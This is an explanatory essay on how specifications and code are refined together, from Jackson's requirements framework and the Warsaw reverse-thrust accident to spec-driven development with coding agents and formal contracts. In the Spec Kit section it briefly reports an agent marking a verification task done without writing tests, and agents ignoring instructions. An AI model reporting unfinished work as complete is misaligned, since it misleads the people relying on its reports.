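# Iterative refinement between specification and code, and what it implies for AI-generated programs

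## Intent, requirements, specification and code

Iterative refinement between specification and code means starting from an imperfect statement of what a program should do, building something from it, comparing the result with what people need, and correcting the statement, the program or both. Around 1980, some computer scientists held that developers should finish the specification before starting the implementation. Others replied that this was impossible, and much of what software engineers now believe about requirements grew out of that disagreement.

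The subject matters again because coding agents now write whole programs from a sentence or two. These agents are AI systems that edit files, run programs and tests, and revise their own code over many steps. The agent supplies the code, and the person supplies the intent, which is what they want from the program, including what they have not said or not yet noticed. A human programmer used to work out how to get from intent to code by asking questions and knowing the business, and someone or something still has to do that.

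### One request, two programs

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a simple example of an ambiguous request: "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". This could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that [1,2,3,2,4] becomes [1,2,3,4], or removing every number that occurs more than once, which leaves [1,3,4]. A typical language model answers with one line of Python that keeps the first copy of each number. The code runs and looks right, but it is wrong for anyone who meant the second reading.

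Keeping one copy is probably what most programmers mean by the phrase, so the model's guess is reasonable, but a user who meant something else gets no warning. Lahiri's remedy is a postcondition, a condition that the output must meet once the function has finished. It requires that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. The output [1,2,3,4] fails this condition because 2 occurs twice in the input.

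That settles the ambiguity, but the postcondition is still too loose. The output [1,1,3,4] passes both parts, since 1, 3 and 4 each occur once in the input and all three are present in the output. So a function could satisfy this specification of "remove duplicates" and still return a list with a duplicate. Nobody would want the repeated 1, and one more condition would exclude it. The output [4,3,1] also passes, and only the user can say whether the order matters.

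Suppose the request comes from a charity that wants to write to everyone on a list of donor numbers. The requirement, a condition that should hold in the world once the program is in use, is that each donor gets exactly one letter. The specification, a statement of how the program should behave, is that the output contains each number from the input exactly once. Keeping one copy of a repeated number is then correct. If the numbers were instead entries in a competition whose rules void any number submitted twice, the other reading, removing every copy, would be correct, even though the request would be worded the same way.

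### What has to agree

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how these things relate in the 1990s. Zave recalls that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood basics such as what a requirement means. Their answer developed into *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). By their definitions, collected for students in the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a requirement expresses what the customer would like to be true of the world, and a domain assumption is a claim about what is true of the world regardless of the program.

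Domain assumptions are necessary because a program interacts directly with only a small part of the world its users care about. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software has no direct access to the car's position. It can only switch the motor and read a sensor. The specification therefore relies on two facts about the equipment. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor goes off. Given these facts, the specification can be "when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off", and the car will stop 0.25 inches below the floor. If wear let the car travel 12 inches instead of 8, the program would still meet its specification, but the car would stop 3.75 inches above the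 floor.

With D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the condition is

D, S ⊢ R

and the program, for its part, must satisfy S. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from D and S by deduction. (Jackson writes E, for environment, in place of D.) Jackson is particular about this being an entailment. The statement "if D and S hold, then R holds" might be true only because of some further fact about the world that nobody wrote down. Under an entailment, a reader with D and S in hand needs no other knowledge of the world to arrive at R.

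If the program satisfies S, the entailment holds and D is true, then R comes true as well. If R is also what people wanted, they have no complaint. An unwelcome result must therefore start in at least one of four places, and the donor letters can go wrong in all of them:

- The code: the program drops the last number on the list, so it does not satisfy S.
- The specification: someone wrote down the other reading. The program follows it faithfully, and a donor whose number is on the list twice gets no letter.
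- A domain assumption: one letter per number means one letter per donor only if each donor has a single number. Someone who signed up twice gets two letters, from a program that meets its specification.
- The requirement: every donor gets exactly one letter, and then couples write in to ask why the charity sent two to the same address.

Jackson (2004), in *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, marks the same four points as the places where a system is exposed to error. These points are harder to separate in practice, because programmers also make requirements errors while they are coding, as Letier notes in the textbook chapter *Requirements Errors*. Written requirements are rarely complete, so programmers fill the gaps from their own beliefs about the users. If the program then does what the programmer intended but not what the users needed, the programmer misunderstood them. The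 one-line answer to "remove duplicates" can be an error of this kind. Its Python has no coding mistake, and debugging it against the prompt would not help, because the prompt permits both readings.

Some errors come from a single ambiguous word. Jackson guards against them with designations, which are careful informal rules for recognising what a term stands for. For example, "mother" might designate the genetic mother, which leaves out stepmothers and adoptive mothers. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator reflected the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, and Jackson argues that the lack of a clear designation for "shut" made the mistake easy. "Duplicate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the extra copy or any number that has a copy elsewhere in the list.

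### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

Jackson's best-known example, from a lecture and a book of 1995, concerns the system that slows an aircraft by reversing the thrust of its engines. The pilot needs it after landing. In the air it is catastrophic, so the software must lock it out. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, writes the argument out in full, and in slightly shortened form it reads:

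- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: reverse thrust is available if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- D1: the wheel pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so S refers to pulses from sensors on the wheels. The deduction is a chain of equivalences that links available thrust to pulses, pulses to turning wheels, and turning wheels to an aircraft moving on the runway. The deduction is valid, but D2 is false, because an aircraft can skid along a wet runway without its wheels turning. The sensors then send no pulses, and software that satisfies S exactly withholds reverse thrust when the pilot badly needs it.

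D2 combines two claims. If the wheels turn only when the aircraft is on the ground, reverse thrust stays off in flight. If the wheels always turn when the aircraft is moving on the ground, reverse thrust is available when the pilot wants it. Only the second claim failed. Easterbrook jokes that the first would fail if mice stowed away in the wheel compartment and exercised on the wheels during the flight. His point is that nobody can list every circumstance in which an assumption might fail. Analysts have to judge which circumstances are likely and harmful enough to justify changing the specification.

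The example is based on an accident on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt overran the runway at Warsaw and caught fire, and two people died. Letier warns that the classroom version simplifies what happened. The actual software applied different conditions to reverse thrust, wheel brakes and ground spoilers, and also checked whether the landing-gear struts were compressed. The designers assumed that after landing, both main landing gears would be on the ground, with either their wheels turning or their shock absorbers compressed. In heavy rain and wind, the aircraft came down on one gear and its wheels skidded, and the pilot could not brake for nine seconds after touchdown. The actual specification was more elaborate than the classroom one, but so was the domain assumption it depended on, and that assumption also failed.

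Accounts of the accident differ over how far to blame the software. Sommerville reports in the textbook section *Reliability requirements* that the inquiry found no errors in the control system and that the braking software had operated according to its specification. According to Letier, the investigators attributed the accident to pilot errors combined with inadequate software design. Both accounts can be right if "design" includes the specification, which Sommerville describes in *Safety requirements* as incomplete because it had not allowed for a rare situation. One can attribute the error to D, which was false, or to S, which was too weak for real conditions. The choice makes little difference to the repair, because engineers cannot make a wet runway behave like a dry one and so have to change the specification, the sensors or the requirement.

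Assumptions about people fail in the same way. In 1992 the London Ambulance Service introduced dispatch software that relied on call takers entering the right location and on crews signalling their arrival on a terminal. Letier reports that many of the assumptions behind it were wrong, that one ambulance arrived eleven hours after the call, and that the inquiry concluded "the computer system itself did not fail in a technical sense". This case is less clear-cut than the runway because the inquiry also found fatal flaws in much of the design, and the service had launched the whole system at once, on a very short deadline, without small-scale trials.

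Analysts can find some false assumptions by reasoning alone. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a method called obstacle analysis, in which analysts negate an assumption and look for conditions that would make the negation true. In one example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. But air conditioning can also raise the engine speed, so the brake could come off on a hot day when the driver intends to stay put. The method depends on somebody thinking of the air conditioning, which at first seems unrelated to handbrakes.

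### Verification and validation

The Warsaw accident illustrates the distinction software engineers make between verification, which establishes that the code meets the specification, and validation, which establishes that the program meets the real need.

Verification compares one written thing with another. If the specification is precise, a computer can do this by testing some inputs or by constructing a proof that covers all of them. Suppose engineers had proved that the simplified braking software makes reverse thrust available if and only if the wheel pulses are on. The proof would be equally valid on wet and dry runways, so it would not show which runway the aircraft is on or whether the difference matters. Similarly, a proof that a function keeps one copy of each number is equally valid whether or not the user wanted that.

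A program can also break its specification while everyone gets what they need, as Letier notes. If the charity's specification required the donor numbers in their original order and the program shuffled them, verification would fail but every letter would still arrive. Successful verification rules out the code as the source of a problem, which leaves the other three places to search.

Easterbrook instead counts the step from D and S to R as part of verification. This makes sense because the step is also a deduction from written statements, so a machine could in principle check it. Easterbrook adds that in practice, writing requirements and domain assumptions precisely enough is hard and perhaps expensive, and people usually do the step by hand if they do it at all. Validation then covers whether we have found all the relevant requirements and whether we have understood the relevant facts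 about the domain. Both require judgement about the world, and competent people can disagree.

Lahiri, who argues for having AI translate informal intent into checkable specifications, holds that the user is the only oracle for a specification, meaning the only source that can determine whether a given behaviour is right. This is plainly true for the list of integers, but it seems incomplete for the runway. A pilot could have confirmed R without hesitation and still not known that D2 was false. That knowledge comes from people who understand how tyres behave on water, from measurement and, in the worst case, from accidents.

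### Why neither comes first

Development does not run straight from R, D and S to the code, as it would if people could write all three down correctly at the outset. *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons why.

The limits of an implementation can force changes to the specification. If "remove duplicates" means discarding every copy of a repeated number, and the numbers arrive in an endless stream, the program can never output anything, because a second copy of any number might still arrive. The specification has to change, perhaps to keep "numbers that do not recur within an hour". Jackson's lift is a physical example. A customer might want the system to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early, but conventional lift equipment cannot tell passengers apart. The customer has to drop the requirement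 or have new sensors installed.

The other reason is that implementation choices suggest additions. A program that discards repeated numbers has to count how often each number occurs, and once it has the counts, somebody will ask for a report of what it removed. On a larger scale, Easterbrook observes that a user shown an early prototype will usually think of many new things for it to do, and that most people did not know they wanted a camera in their phone until they saw one.

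The argument from limits is the weaker of the two, because an experienced specifier can foresee many limits and account for them. It is much harder to collect in advance the wishes that occur to people only when they see the system working. Even if both arguments hold, a written specification can still be useful. Easterbrook still recommends stating the problem separately, at whatever stage, because it lets people ask whether they have the right problem independently of whether the design solves it.

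Berry and Wing (1984), in *Specifying and Prototyping*, suggested that whether a project begins with a formal specification or a prototype may matter less than working through the problem twice. Projects of both kinds had succeeded, and in both the delivered program came from a second pass, after a machine had checked the first. Berry and Wing called their conclusions conjectures at best. They had looked only at successful projects, so they could not tell whether failed ones had also made two passes.

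Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), give seven reasons why no software project proceeds in the ideal order, although its finished documents may make it look as if it did. The people who commission software do not know exactly what they want and cannot tell all that they know. Many details emerge only during implementation, and some of them invalidate the design. Even with every fact available, people cannot take in so much detail at once. Circumstances outside the project change. People make mistakes, bring along favourite ideas from earlier work, and reuse software made for another purpose because it saves effort.

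Parnas and Clements nevertheless advise developers to "fake it" by following the ideal order as closely as possible and writing the documents it would have produced. When a later change invalidates a design document, the developers should rewrite it and everything that depends on it as if the change had been part of the original design. The pretence helps designers decide what to do next and gives outside reviewers something to measure progress against. However, a polished specification is poor evidence of how anyone arrived at it. Parnas and Clements make the same point about the small programs in textbooks, which have been revised to show what their authors wish had happened.

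A polished specification is the result of somebody else's corrections, so a coding agent's success when starting from one is weak evidence of how it would handle the vague request that came first. The seven reasons also do not all apply equally to a coding agent. A machine may well cope with more detail at once than a person can, but that does not help when customers do not yet know what they want or when circumstances change halfway through.

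The work therefore proceeds in a loop. Someone states, as well as they can at that point, what the program should do. They turn parts of the statement into checks, meaning anything that can mechanically reject a program, such as a test or a proof obligation. Where the statement is ambiguous, they ask the requester what was meant. A programmer or a coding agent builds the program, runs the checks, and corrects the code or the specification, whichever is wrong. When people use the program, some of them encounter conditions the specification did not account for. They then change what they ask for, and the next round begins with a program that others may already depend on.

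## Deciding how much to specify before coding

The person who starts the loop has to decide how much to write before a coding agent builds anything. They can write a prompt of a sentence or two, then add more prompts once there is a program to look at. They can also write a specification for each feature, which someone reviews before the agent starts coding. The most ambitious option is to keep the specification as the main artefact, so that people edit only the specification and an agent regenerates the code from it.

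Since 2025, developers have used the term spec-driven development for writing a specification before generating code with AI. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels. Spec-first means writing a specification and using it for the task at hand. Spec-anchored means also keeping it for later changes to the feature. Spec-as-source means people never edit the code. Every approach Böckeler found was at least spec-first, but the tools often left unclear how to maintain the specification afterwards.

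### What speaks for each

The argument for short prompts is that they quickly give a person something to try. *Spec-Driven Development* (Zaninotto, 2025) describes building a 3D sculpting tool with a coding agent in about ten hours, one small feature at a time and without a specification. The instructions were often short and vague. Some led to dead ends, but these mattered little because each attempt was quick.

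The argument for writing a specification for each feature is that a prompt alone leaves too much to guesswork. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) gives the example "add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the model to guess at possibly thousands of unstated requirements. Some guesses will be wrong, and the developer may not find out which until late in the work. People can also interpret the same request differently. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) imagines a team building "notification preferences". The product manager means a switch for each channel, one engineer builds a single on/off switch, and another expects the program to follow the device's settings. A written paragraph could have exposed the disagreement before anyone wrote code.

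That argument is stronger for teams than for someone working alone. *Engineering the Frontier Firm* (Orint and Hirning, 2026) reports that Microsoft's IT organisation turned to spec-driven development after finding that AI tools sped up individual developers but not teams. Microsoft owns GitHub and promotes the method to customers, so it is not a neutral source.

Keeping the specification as the source could bring greater benefits. Brooker, in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, argues that an agent with a clear specification can work for long periods without a person involved in each round of coding and testing, and that one specification can yield versions in several programming languages. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon, which makes the spec-driven tool Kiro. Breunig (2026), in *The Spec Driven Development Triangle*, took the idea to its limit by publishing a software library that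 contains no code. It consists of a description, about 750 examples of inputs with their expected outputs, and a paragraph of instructions to paste into a coding agent. The library turns timestamps into phrases such as "five hours ago", which suits the method because examples can specify most of the task.

### Spec Kit, file by file

Spec Kit is GitHub's free set of templates and commands for coding agents. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* explains it through Taskify, a task board for a small team. At most steps the person types a command and a few sentences, and the agent drafts a file in Markdown, a simple text format:

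- `constitution.md` holds rules for the whole project. The person states them (for Taskify, validate all user input, use microservices and document the code), and the agent writes them up.
- `spec.md` describes what the feature should do and why. The person asks for five predefined users, three sample projects, cards that move between four columns, and no login for now. The agent drafts the specification, asks about gaps such as who may comment on a card, and adds the answers to the file.
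- `plan.md` covers the technology. The person chooses the database and other components, and the agent drafts a design with supporting documents.
- A checklist covers the quality of the requirements, such as whether they are complete and consistent. The agent writes the items, and the reviewer decides which to tick.
- `tasks.md` lists the coding jobs in the order they depend on one another. The agent drafts the list and can then report conflicts between the specification, the plan and the tasks.
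- The code comes last. The agent works through the tasks, compares the code with the three documents, and adds tasks for anything missing. The person repeats the two commands until no gaps remain.

GitHub tells developers not to leave a phase until they have validated its output. But in practice, typing the next command counts as approval, whether or not the developer has read the file. GitHub's guide describes one automatic check, in which the agent looks for unticked checklist items before coding and asks whether to go ahead. For smaller features, the guide offers a shorter path that skips the clarifying questions, the reviewer's checklist and the report on conflicts.

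The agent's final comparison is verification, so it can reveal that the board lacks a column mentioned in the specification, but not that the team would have preferred a calendar.

### What happened when developers tried it

Böckeler tried Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl, in September 2025. According to a 2026 summary of her article, she valued the principle of writing a structured specification first but found that the tools produced too much to review and gave a false sense of control. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) with sixteen acceptance criteria (conditions for calling a story finished). The agents also ignored some of their instructions, so reviewing the documents carefully did not guarantee that the code would follow them. Böckeler had not used the tools for long on a real codebase and still had many questions about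 how they would work there.

Other developers had similar trouble. Zaninotto cites a request to show the current date in a time-tracking app, for which Spec Kit produced eight files and 1,300 lines of text. In another example, the agent marked the task "verify implementation" as done after writing instructions for manual testing but no unit tests. Zaninotto grants that the documents help agents stay on task and occasionally catch a case the developer missed, but does not think this justifies reading them.

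Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025) has the most useful figures. A developer removed a feature for managing race tracks from a go-karting app, rebuilt it with Spec Kit in two stages, and compared the effort with that of their usual short prompts.

| | Spec Kit, both stages | Short prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 57 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Markdown produced | 4,839 lines | none |
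| Code produced | about 990 lines | about 1,000 lines |
| Review and testing | about 5.5 hours | 24 minutes |

The developer spent two hours of the review on planning documents that they may not have needed to read. Even without those two hours, the specified version took about 3.5 hours, compared with 24 minutes for the other, and was no better.

The trial involved one developer, who used a 2025 model on a hobby app and had built the feature before. Someone who knows what they want has little to learn from a specification and can quickly spot a wrong guess in the code. The trial is good evidence against writing thousands of lines of documentation for a small, familiar feature, but much weaker evidence about a team building something new. Spec Kit's own maintainers do not put every change through the full workflow, according to GitHub's *Spec Kit* page, and small fixes can go through ordinary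 review and testing.

### The waterfall dispute

Zaninotto and the Scott Logic developer both call spec-driven development a return to the waterfall model, in which developers finish the requirements, then the design, then the code, and test at the end.

The usual source for the waterfall model is Winston Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), which does not use the word "waterfall". Royce drew the stages in sequence and then warned that carrying them out that way "is risky and invites failure". Testing comes late, and until then developers can only analyse the program's timing and storage on paper. If the test results are unacceptable, they may have to redesign the program or change the requirements. One of Royce's remedies was to build a new kind of program twice, at least in its critical parts, and deliver the second version to the customer. In a thirty-month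 project, the developers might spend ten months on a pilot version first.

Royce also wanted extensive documentation and the customer's involvement before final delivery, so both sides of the present dispute could quote his paper. The second pass it describes is close to the pattern Berry and Wing later noticed in successful projects.

In response to the criticism that spec-driven development is a form of waterfall, Brooker says it means making the specification explicit, keeping it under version control and revising it as people learn more, rather than finishing the design early. Brooker advises against writing the entire specification in advance because teams rarely know all their requirements at the start, and one purpose of development is to discover them, mostly through feedback from users.

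The two sides agree that requirements emerge along the way, but disagree about what people should edit when that happens and how long each round takes. Brooker expects rounds to be quicker with AI but gives no figures. In the Scott Logic trial, the developer spent much of the time reading documents before there was a program to try, which is the part of the waterfall model that Royce warned about. But Brooker's argument does not require so much text. A person could write a three-sentence specification, run the resulting program and revise the specification. The waterfall criticism is fair given how people used these tools in 2025, but it does not refute the idea of a specification that people keep and revise.

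People who revise only the specification need some other way to deal with errors that lie in the code. The first Spec Kit version of the go-karting feature failed because the code never loaded the list of tracks into one of its forms. The specification was already correct, so the developer fixed the bug by pasting the error message into the chat. Spec Kit has since added an optional workflow for bugs, in which the agent assesses the cause, fixes it and tests the fix.

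Old documents also cause trouble if nobody maintains them. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* warns that an agent given old plans, current requirements and outdated design notes cannot tell which still apply. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* asks teams to choose a policy: keep each specification as an unchanging historical record, maintain it and regenerate the other documents from it, or update it with discoveries from the code and plans. The last two take continuing work, and the first helps only if the agent does not mistake the record for current instructions.

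### Requirements that appear only in use

A discoverable requirement is one that people recognise only after using a running version. The charity's requirement to send one letter per household was discoverable, because nobody thought of it until couples complained. In *A Blast from the Past*, Tornhill objects to spec-driven development for this reason, arguing that implementation is part of discovering what to build and not just carrying out a known plan.

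People can only guess at such requirements in advance. A developer writing for INNOQ (2026) describes a simple story, "Create User Profile", that grew to nineteen acceptance criteria. The developer spent some of the effort on cases that might never occur, or that two rounds with the agent could probably have settled. A wrong guess takes time to write and review, and more time to remove from the specification, the plan and the code.

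Some of this effort is still worthwhile. Suppose that a criterion takes c minutes to write and review now, that the probability of needing it is p, and that leaving it out and adding it later would cost r minutes. Writing it now pays if

p × r > c

If c is 3 minutes, p is one half and r is 5 minutes, the expected saving is 2.5 minutes, which is less than c, so it is better to wait. Coding agents lower r because they make many features quick to add. They also draft criteria almost instantly, but a person still has to read them, so c falls less than it might seem.

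For some requirements, r also has to include the harm done before anyone notices the omission. If a specification omits when reverse thrust has to work on a wet runway, that harm can include deaths, so the requirement should be settled before any plane lands. Minor omissions can also go unnoticed. Someone who wanted every number that appears more than once removed entirely may accept a list that still contains one copy of each. It therefore makes sense to specify in advance the requirements whose omission would be dangerous, hard to fix or hard to notice, and to leave layout and convenience until there is a program to try.

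### Rebuilding an agent from 926 words

If an agent is to regenerate a program from its specification, the text has to settle everything that matters. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tested this with a specification for a coding agent. A language model wrote the 926-word text, which covers the commands the agent accepts, how it handles conversations and errors, and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. The coding agent Claude Code then implemented the specification in a single Python file, with no manual edits. Monperrus gave the same specification to the new agent, which implemented it again. In Monperrus's notation, where s is the specification and F turns a specification and an agent into a program,

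agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the specification s. The conclusion is that developers should review and preserve the specification rather than the code, which an agent can regenerate at any time.

The result is striking for a specification of only 926 words, but it also depends on the language model inside each agent, which the notation leaves out. Monperrus reports that earlier or smaller models fail at the task, so the specification is sufficient only when combined with the knowledge already in a recent model. That knowledge presumably includes a good deal about how people build coding agents, and it would help less with a charity's rules for writing to donors. Monperrus also leaves open whether the method works for much longer specifications. The Attractor project has published one of about 34,900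 words, but checking a program against a text that long is harder.

To find ambiguities, Monperrus suggests giving the specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and comparing the visible behaviour of their programs. Any difference points to something the text does not settle. Monperrus offers this as a rule of thumb and does not report testing it.

Disagreement between implementations is stronger evidence that a specification is ambiguous than agreement is that it is clear. Two language models asked to "remove duplicates" may both keep the first copy of each number, and the test would miss the ambiguity. Independent implementers are useful only if they have different habits. A difference can also be harmless, for instance when two programs return the same numbers in a different order and the order doesn't matter.

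### Whether a detailed specification is already code

An old objection holds that a specification detailed enough to determine a program is itself a program, so writing one saves no work. The blog Haskell for all makes the point with a specification for software that manages coding agents, parts of which it calls "prose dumps of code". One passage gives the delay before retrying a failed job as

delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum)

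in milliseconds. The software waits 10 seconds after the first failure, 20 after the second and 40 after the third, up to a maximum. A programmer could copy this line into the code almost unchanged.

Chlipala, in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, answers that specifications and programs lie on a spectrum, but that a good specification differs in two ways. It explains what result people want without explaining how to compute it, and it leaves open whatever they do not care about. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, does both. The two readings of "remove duplicates" come out as:

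```sql
SELECT DISTINCT number FROM donors;

SELECT number FROM donors
GROUP BY number HAVING COUNT(*) = 1;
```

The first query returns one copy of each number, and the second returns only the numbers that occur once. Neither specifies how to find the repeats. The database might sort the list or keep a record of the numbers it has already read, and it can return the results in any order.

The objection is right that somebody has to choose between the two readings, whatever language they write in. But a specification can omit the many choices in a program that nobody needs to make in advance. The retry rule could require only that delays grow after each failure and never exceed the maximum. If other software depends on the exact delays, the formula belongs in the specification even though it looks like code.

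Chlipala's answer offers little support for specifications in Markdown, because Chlipala wants to replace English with unambiguous languages and have a machine check a proof that each generated program meets its specification. The specification should be so precise that any program satisfying it is acceptable, even one written by the company's biggest competitor. The loose postcondition for "remove duplicates" is not precise enough, since the competitor could deliver [1,1,3,4]. Chlipala admits that writing such specifications can be hard and error-prone, and expects people to test and review them much as they now do with code.

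SQL itself does not fully meet the ideal. Its queries usually contain no requirements about speed, and experienced users often spend a lot of time adjusting them to run faster. Giving the implementer freedom can also inconvenience users, who come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Chlipala's main response for now is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help developers avoid them. That would not help the charity's staff much if they had got used to receiving donor numbers in ascending order, because a regenerated program could change the order and still meet its specification.

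## Turning the specification into checks

Lahiri credits tools such as Spec Kit with making AI-written code easier to trace to its requirements, but points out that the requirements stay informal, so no machine can check the code against them. The next step in the loop is to turn at least part of the Markdown specification into checks.

Suppose the charity wants to thank everyone who gave in both of the last two years. It has a list of donor numbers for each year and needs a function, `shared`, that returns the numbers on both lists, without repeats and in any order. A developer can check this function in several ways, which differ in how many inputs they cover and how much work they take.

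### From one example to every input

An example test gives one input and its expected output:

```python
assert shared([1, 2], [2, 3]) == [2]
```

This example takes seconds to write, and anyone at the charity can read it. It rules out programs that get this case wrong, but a function that returns [2] for every input would pass. More examples help only if someone thinks of the right ones. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* warns that a developer and a language model can forget the same case, such as an empty list, so the tests pass even though the program is broken.

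A runtime contract is a condition that the program checks each time it runs, such as "every number in the result is on both lists". It covers real inputs that nobody thought to test. However, it takes extra computing time and catches an error only when the error occurs during a run. The charity would learn of the fault on the day of the mailing, but before the letters went out.

In a property-based test, the developer states a condition and a tool tries it on many random inputs. In Imperial College London's example, a sorting function, the developer requires that no element of the output be larger than the next, and the Python library Hypothesis looks for an input list whose output breaks this rule. This finds odd inputs that people overlook, but a good property is harder to write than a good example of an input and its expected output. The sorting property constrains only the order, so a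 function that always returned an empty list would pass. A single ordinary example would catch that, so it is worth keeping both kinds of test.

A logical contract is a similar condition written in a language such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust programs) or Lean, where a tool checks a proof that the code meets the condition for every permitted input. A proof therefore covers cases that no test has tried, but it may not find many bugs in code that is already well tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in that library. The work did find incorrect safety comments and missing annotations, because people had to state exactly what each function needs when they wrote the formal conditions.

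Proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, and AI systems have made them much cheaper. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), a system called CryptoProver started from contracts for a production library's top-level functions and wrote the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had coding agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language. For the encryption scheme FrodoKEM, the agent needed about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that the cost fell by a factor of 20 to 40, but this rests on a single comparison.

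Someone still has to decide what to prove. Imperial College London argues that a complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. The verified part also has to work with unverified databases and libraries.

A domain-specific language is a small language for describing one kind of task. A compiler turns each description into a program, so nobody has to write the code separately. One such language, 3D, describes the layout of binary messages such as network packets. Its compiler, EverParse, produces C code that reads these messages without memory errors and accepts exactly the ones the description allows. Most of the work comes at the start, because experts have to design the language and prove the compiler correct. The result can't be used for other kinds of task, so `shared` couldn't be written in 3D.

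The description can still be wrong. Network protocols usually send the most significant byte of a number first, and *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) notes that someone could easily forget to specify this. The verified parser would then misread the number every time.

### Measuring a specification against examples

If only the user can say whether a specification is right, as Lahiri holds, a second specification written by an expert would not settle the matter, since it too might misstate what the user wants. But few users can read a logical contract, so asking them to approve one may not help much. They can more easily say whether a particular output is right. Lahiri therefore uses examples as a partial substitute for the user and measures two things:

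- Soundness: the specification accepts the correct outputs.
- Completeness: the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The wrong outputs come from mutation, which means making small changes to correct ones.

For a given set of examples,

completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried

Neither measure needs a program, so a developer can apply both before any coding starts.

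Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, tested a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the common elements of two lists. Human reviewers had labelled it strong. For lists A and B, it requires that no number occur twice in the result, and that

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ A and x ∈ B

In words, if a number is in the result, then it is in both lists. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔, "if and only if", adds the converse: if a number is in both lists, then it is in the result. Take A = [1,2] and B = [2,3], where the correct output is [2]. Both versions accept [2], so both are sound on this example. They differ on one of four wrong outputs:

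| Wrong output | One-way version (⇒) | Two-way version (⇔) |
|---|---|---|
| [] | accepts | rejects, because 2 is missing |
| [1] | rejects, because 1 is not in B | rejects |
| [3] | rejects, because 3 is not in A | rejects |
| [2,2] | rejects, because 2 occurs twice | rejects |
| Completeness | 3/4 | 4/4 |

The one-way version doesn't require the result to contain anything, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and the charity would thank nobody. The two-way version still needs the rule against repeats, because it would otherwise accept [2,2].

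The score depends on which wrong outputs someone tries. With only [1], [3] and [2,2], the one-way version would have scored 3/3. Lahiri's tool changed lists by dropping an element or inserting a random number. Dropping an element exposed the fault, because for the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] the GPT-4 specification accepted [4] and [5] as well as the correct [4,5]. It scored 0.6. Lahiri says the mutations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, which is hard to arrange. A mutation can also produce a right answer by accident, such as [5,4] where the order is irrelevant, so a score below 1 does not always mean a fault.

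The tool's results mostly matched the human labels on the 64 specifications it could check. It also found mistakes in the examples, which are easier to review than logic but still need reviewing. In one test for a function that cubes numbers, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125.

### Specifications written by AI systems

In 2024, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had language models write postconditions from informal descriptions. They tested the postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. Lahiri reports that the postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from program runs. This was an early sign that models could capture some of what a function was meant to do. Researchers have since studied whether models can write the whole specification.

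*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which turns an English description into a Lean specification. It first splits the description into separate requirements. "Find the most frequent element" becomes three: the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often, and there must be a rule for ties. For each requirement, a language model writes examples that the specification should accept, along with invalid inputs and wrong outputs that it should reject.

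The system then drafts a specification and has Lean try to prove that it handles each example correctly. In one example, 1 and 2 tied, and the first draft accepted the wrong number. VeriSpecGen had recorded that this example belonged to the tie rule, so the model revised only that clause. Once a draft passes every example, the model tries to invent new examples that the draft fails.

VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on the specification task of VERINA, a set of Lean programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.5. The same model scored 59.0% when it wrote specifications directly. Ye and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the method, with a smaller model for comparison:

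| VERINA score (%) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification directly | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Revising it by the model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Revising it after failed examples, without separate requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| Full method without the attempts to break it | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full method | 86.6 | 50.3 |

For the smaller model, failed examples did more harm than good until the system also indicated which requirement each one concerned.

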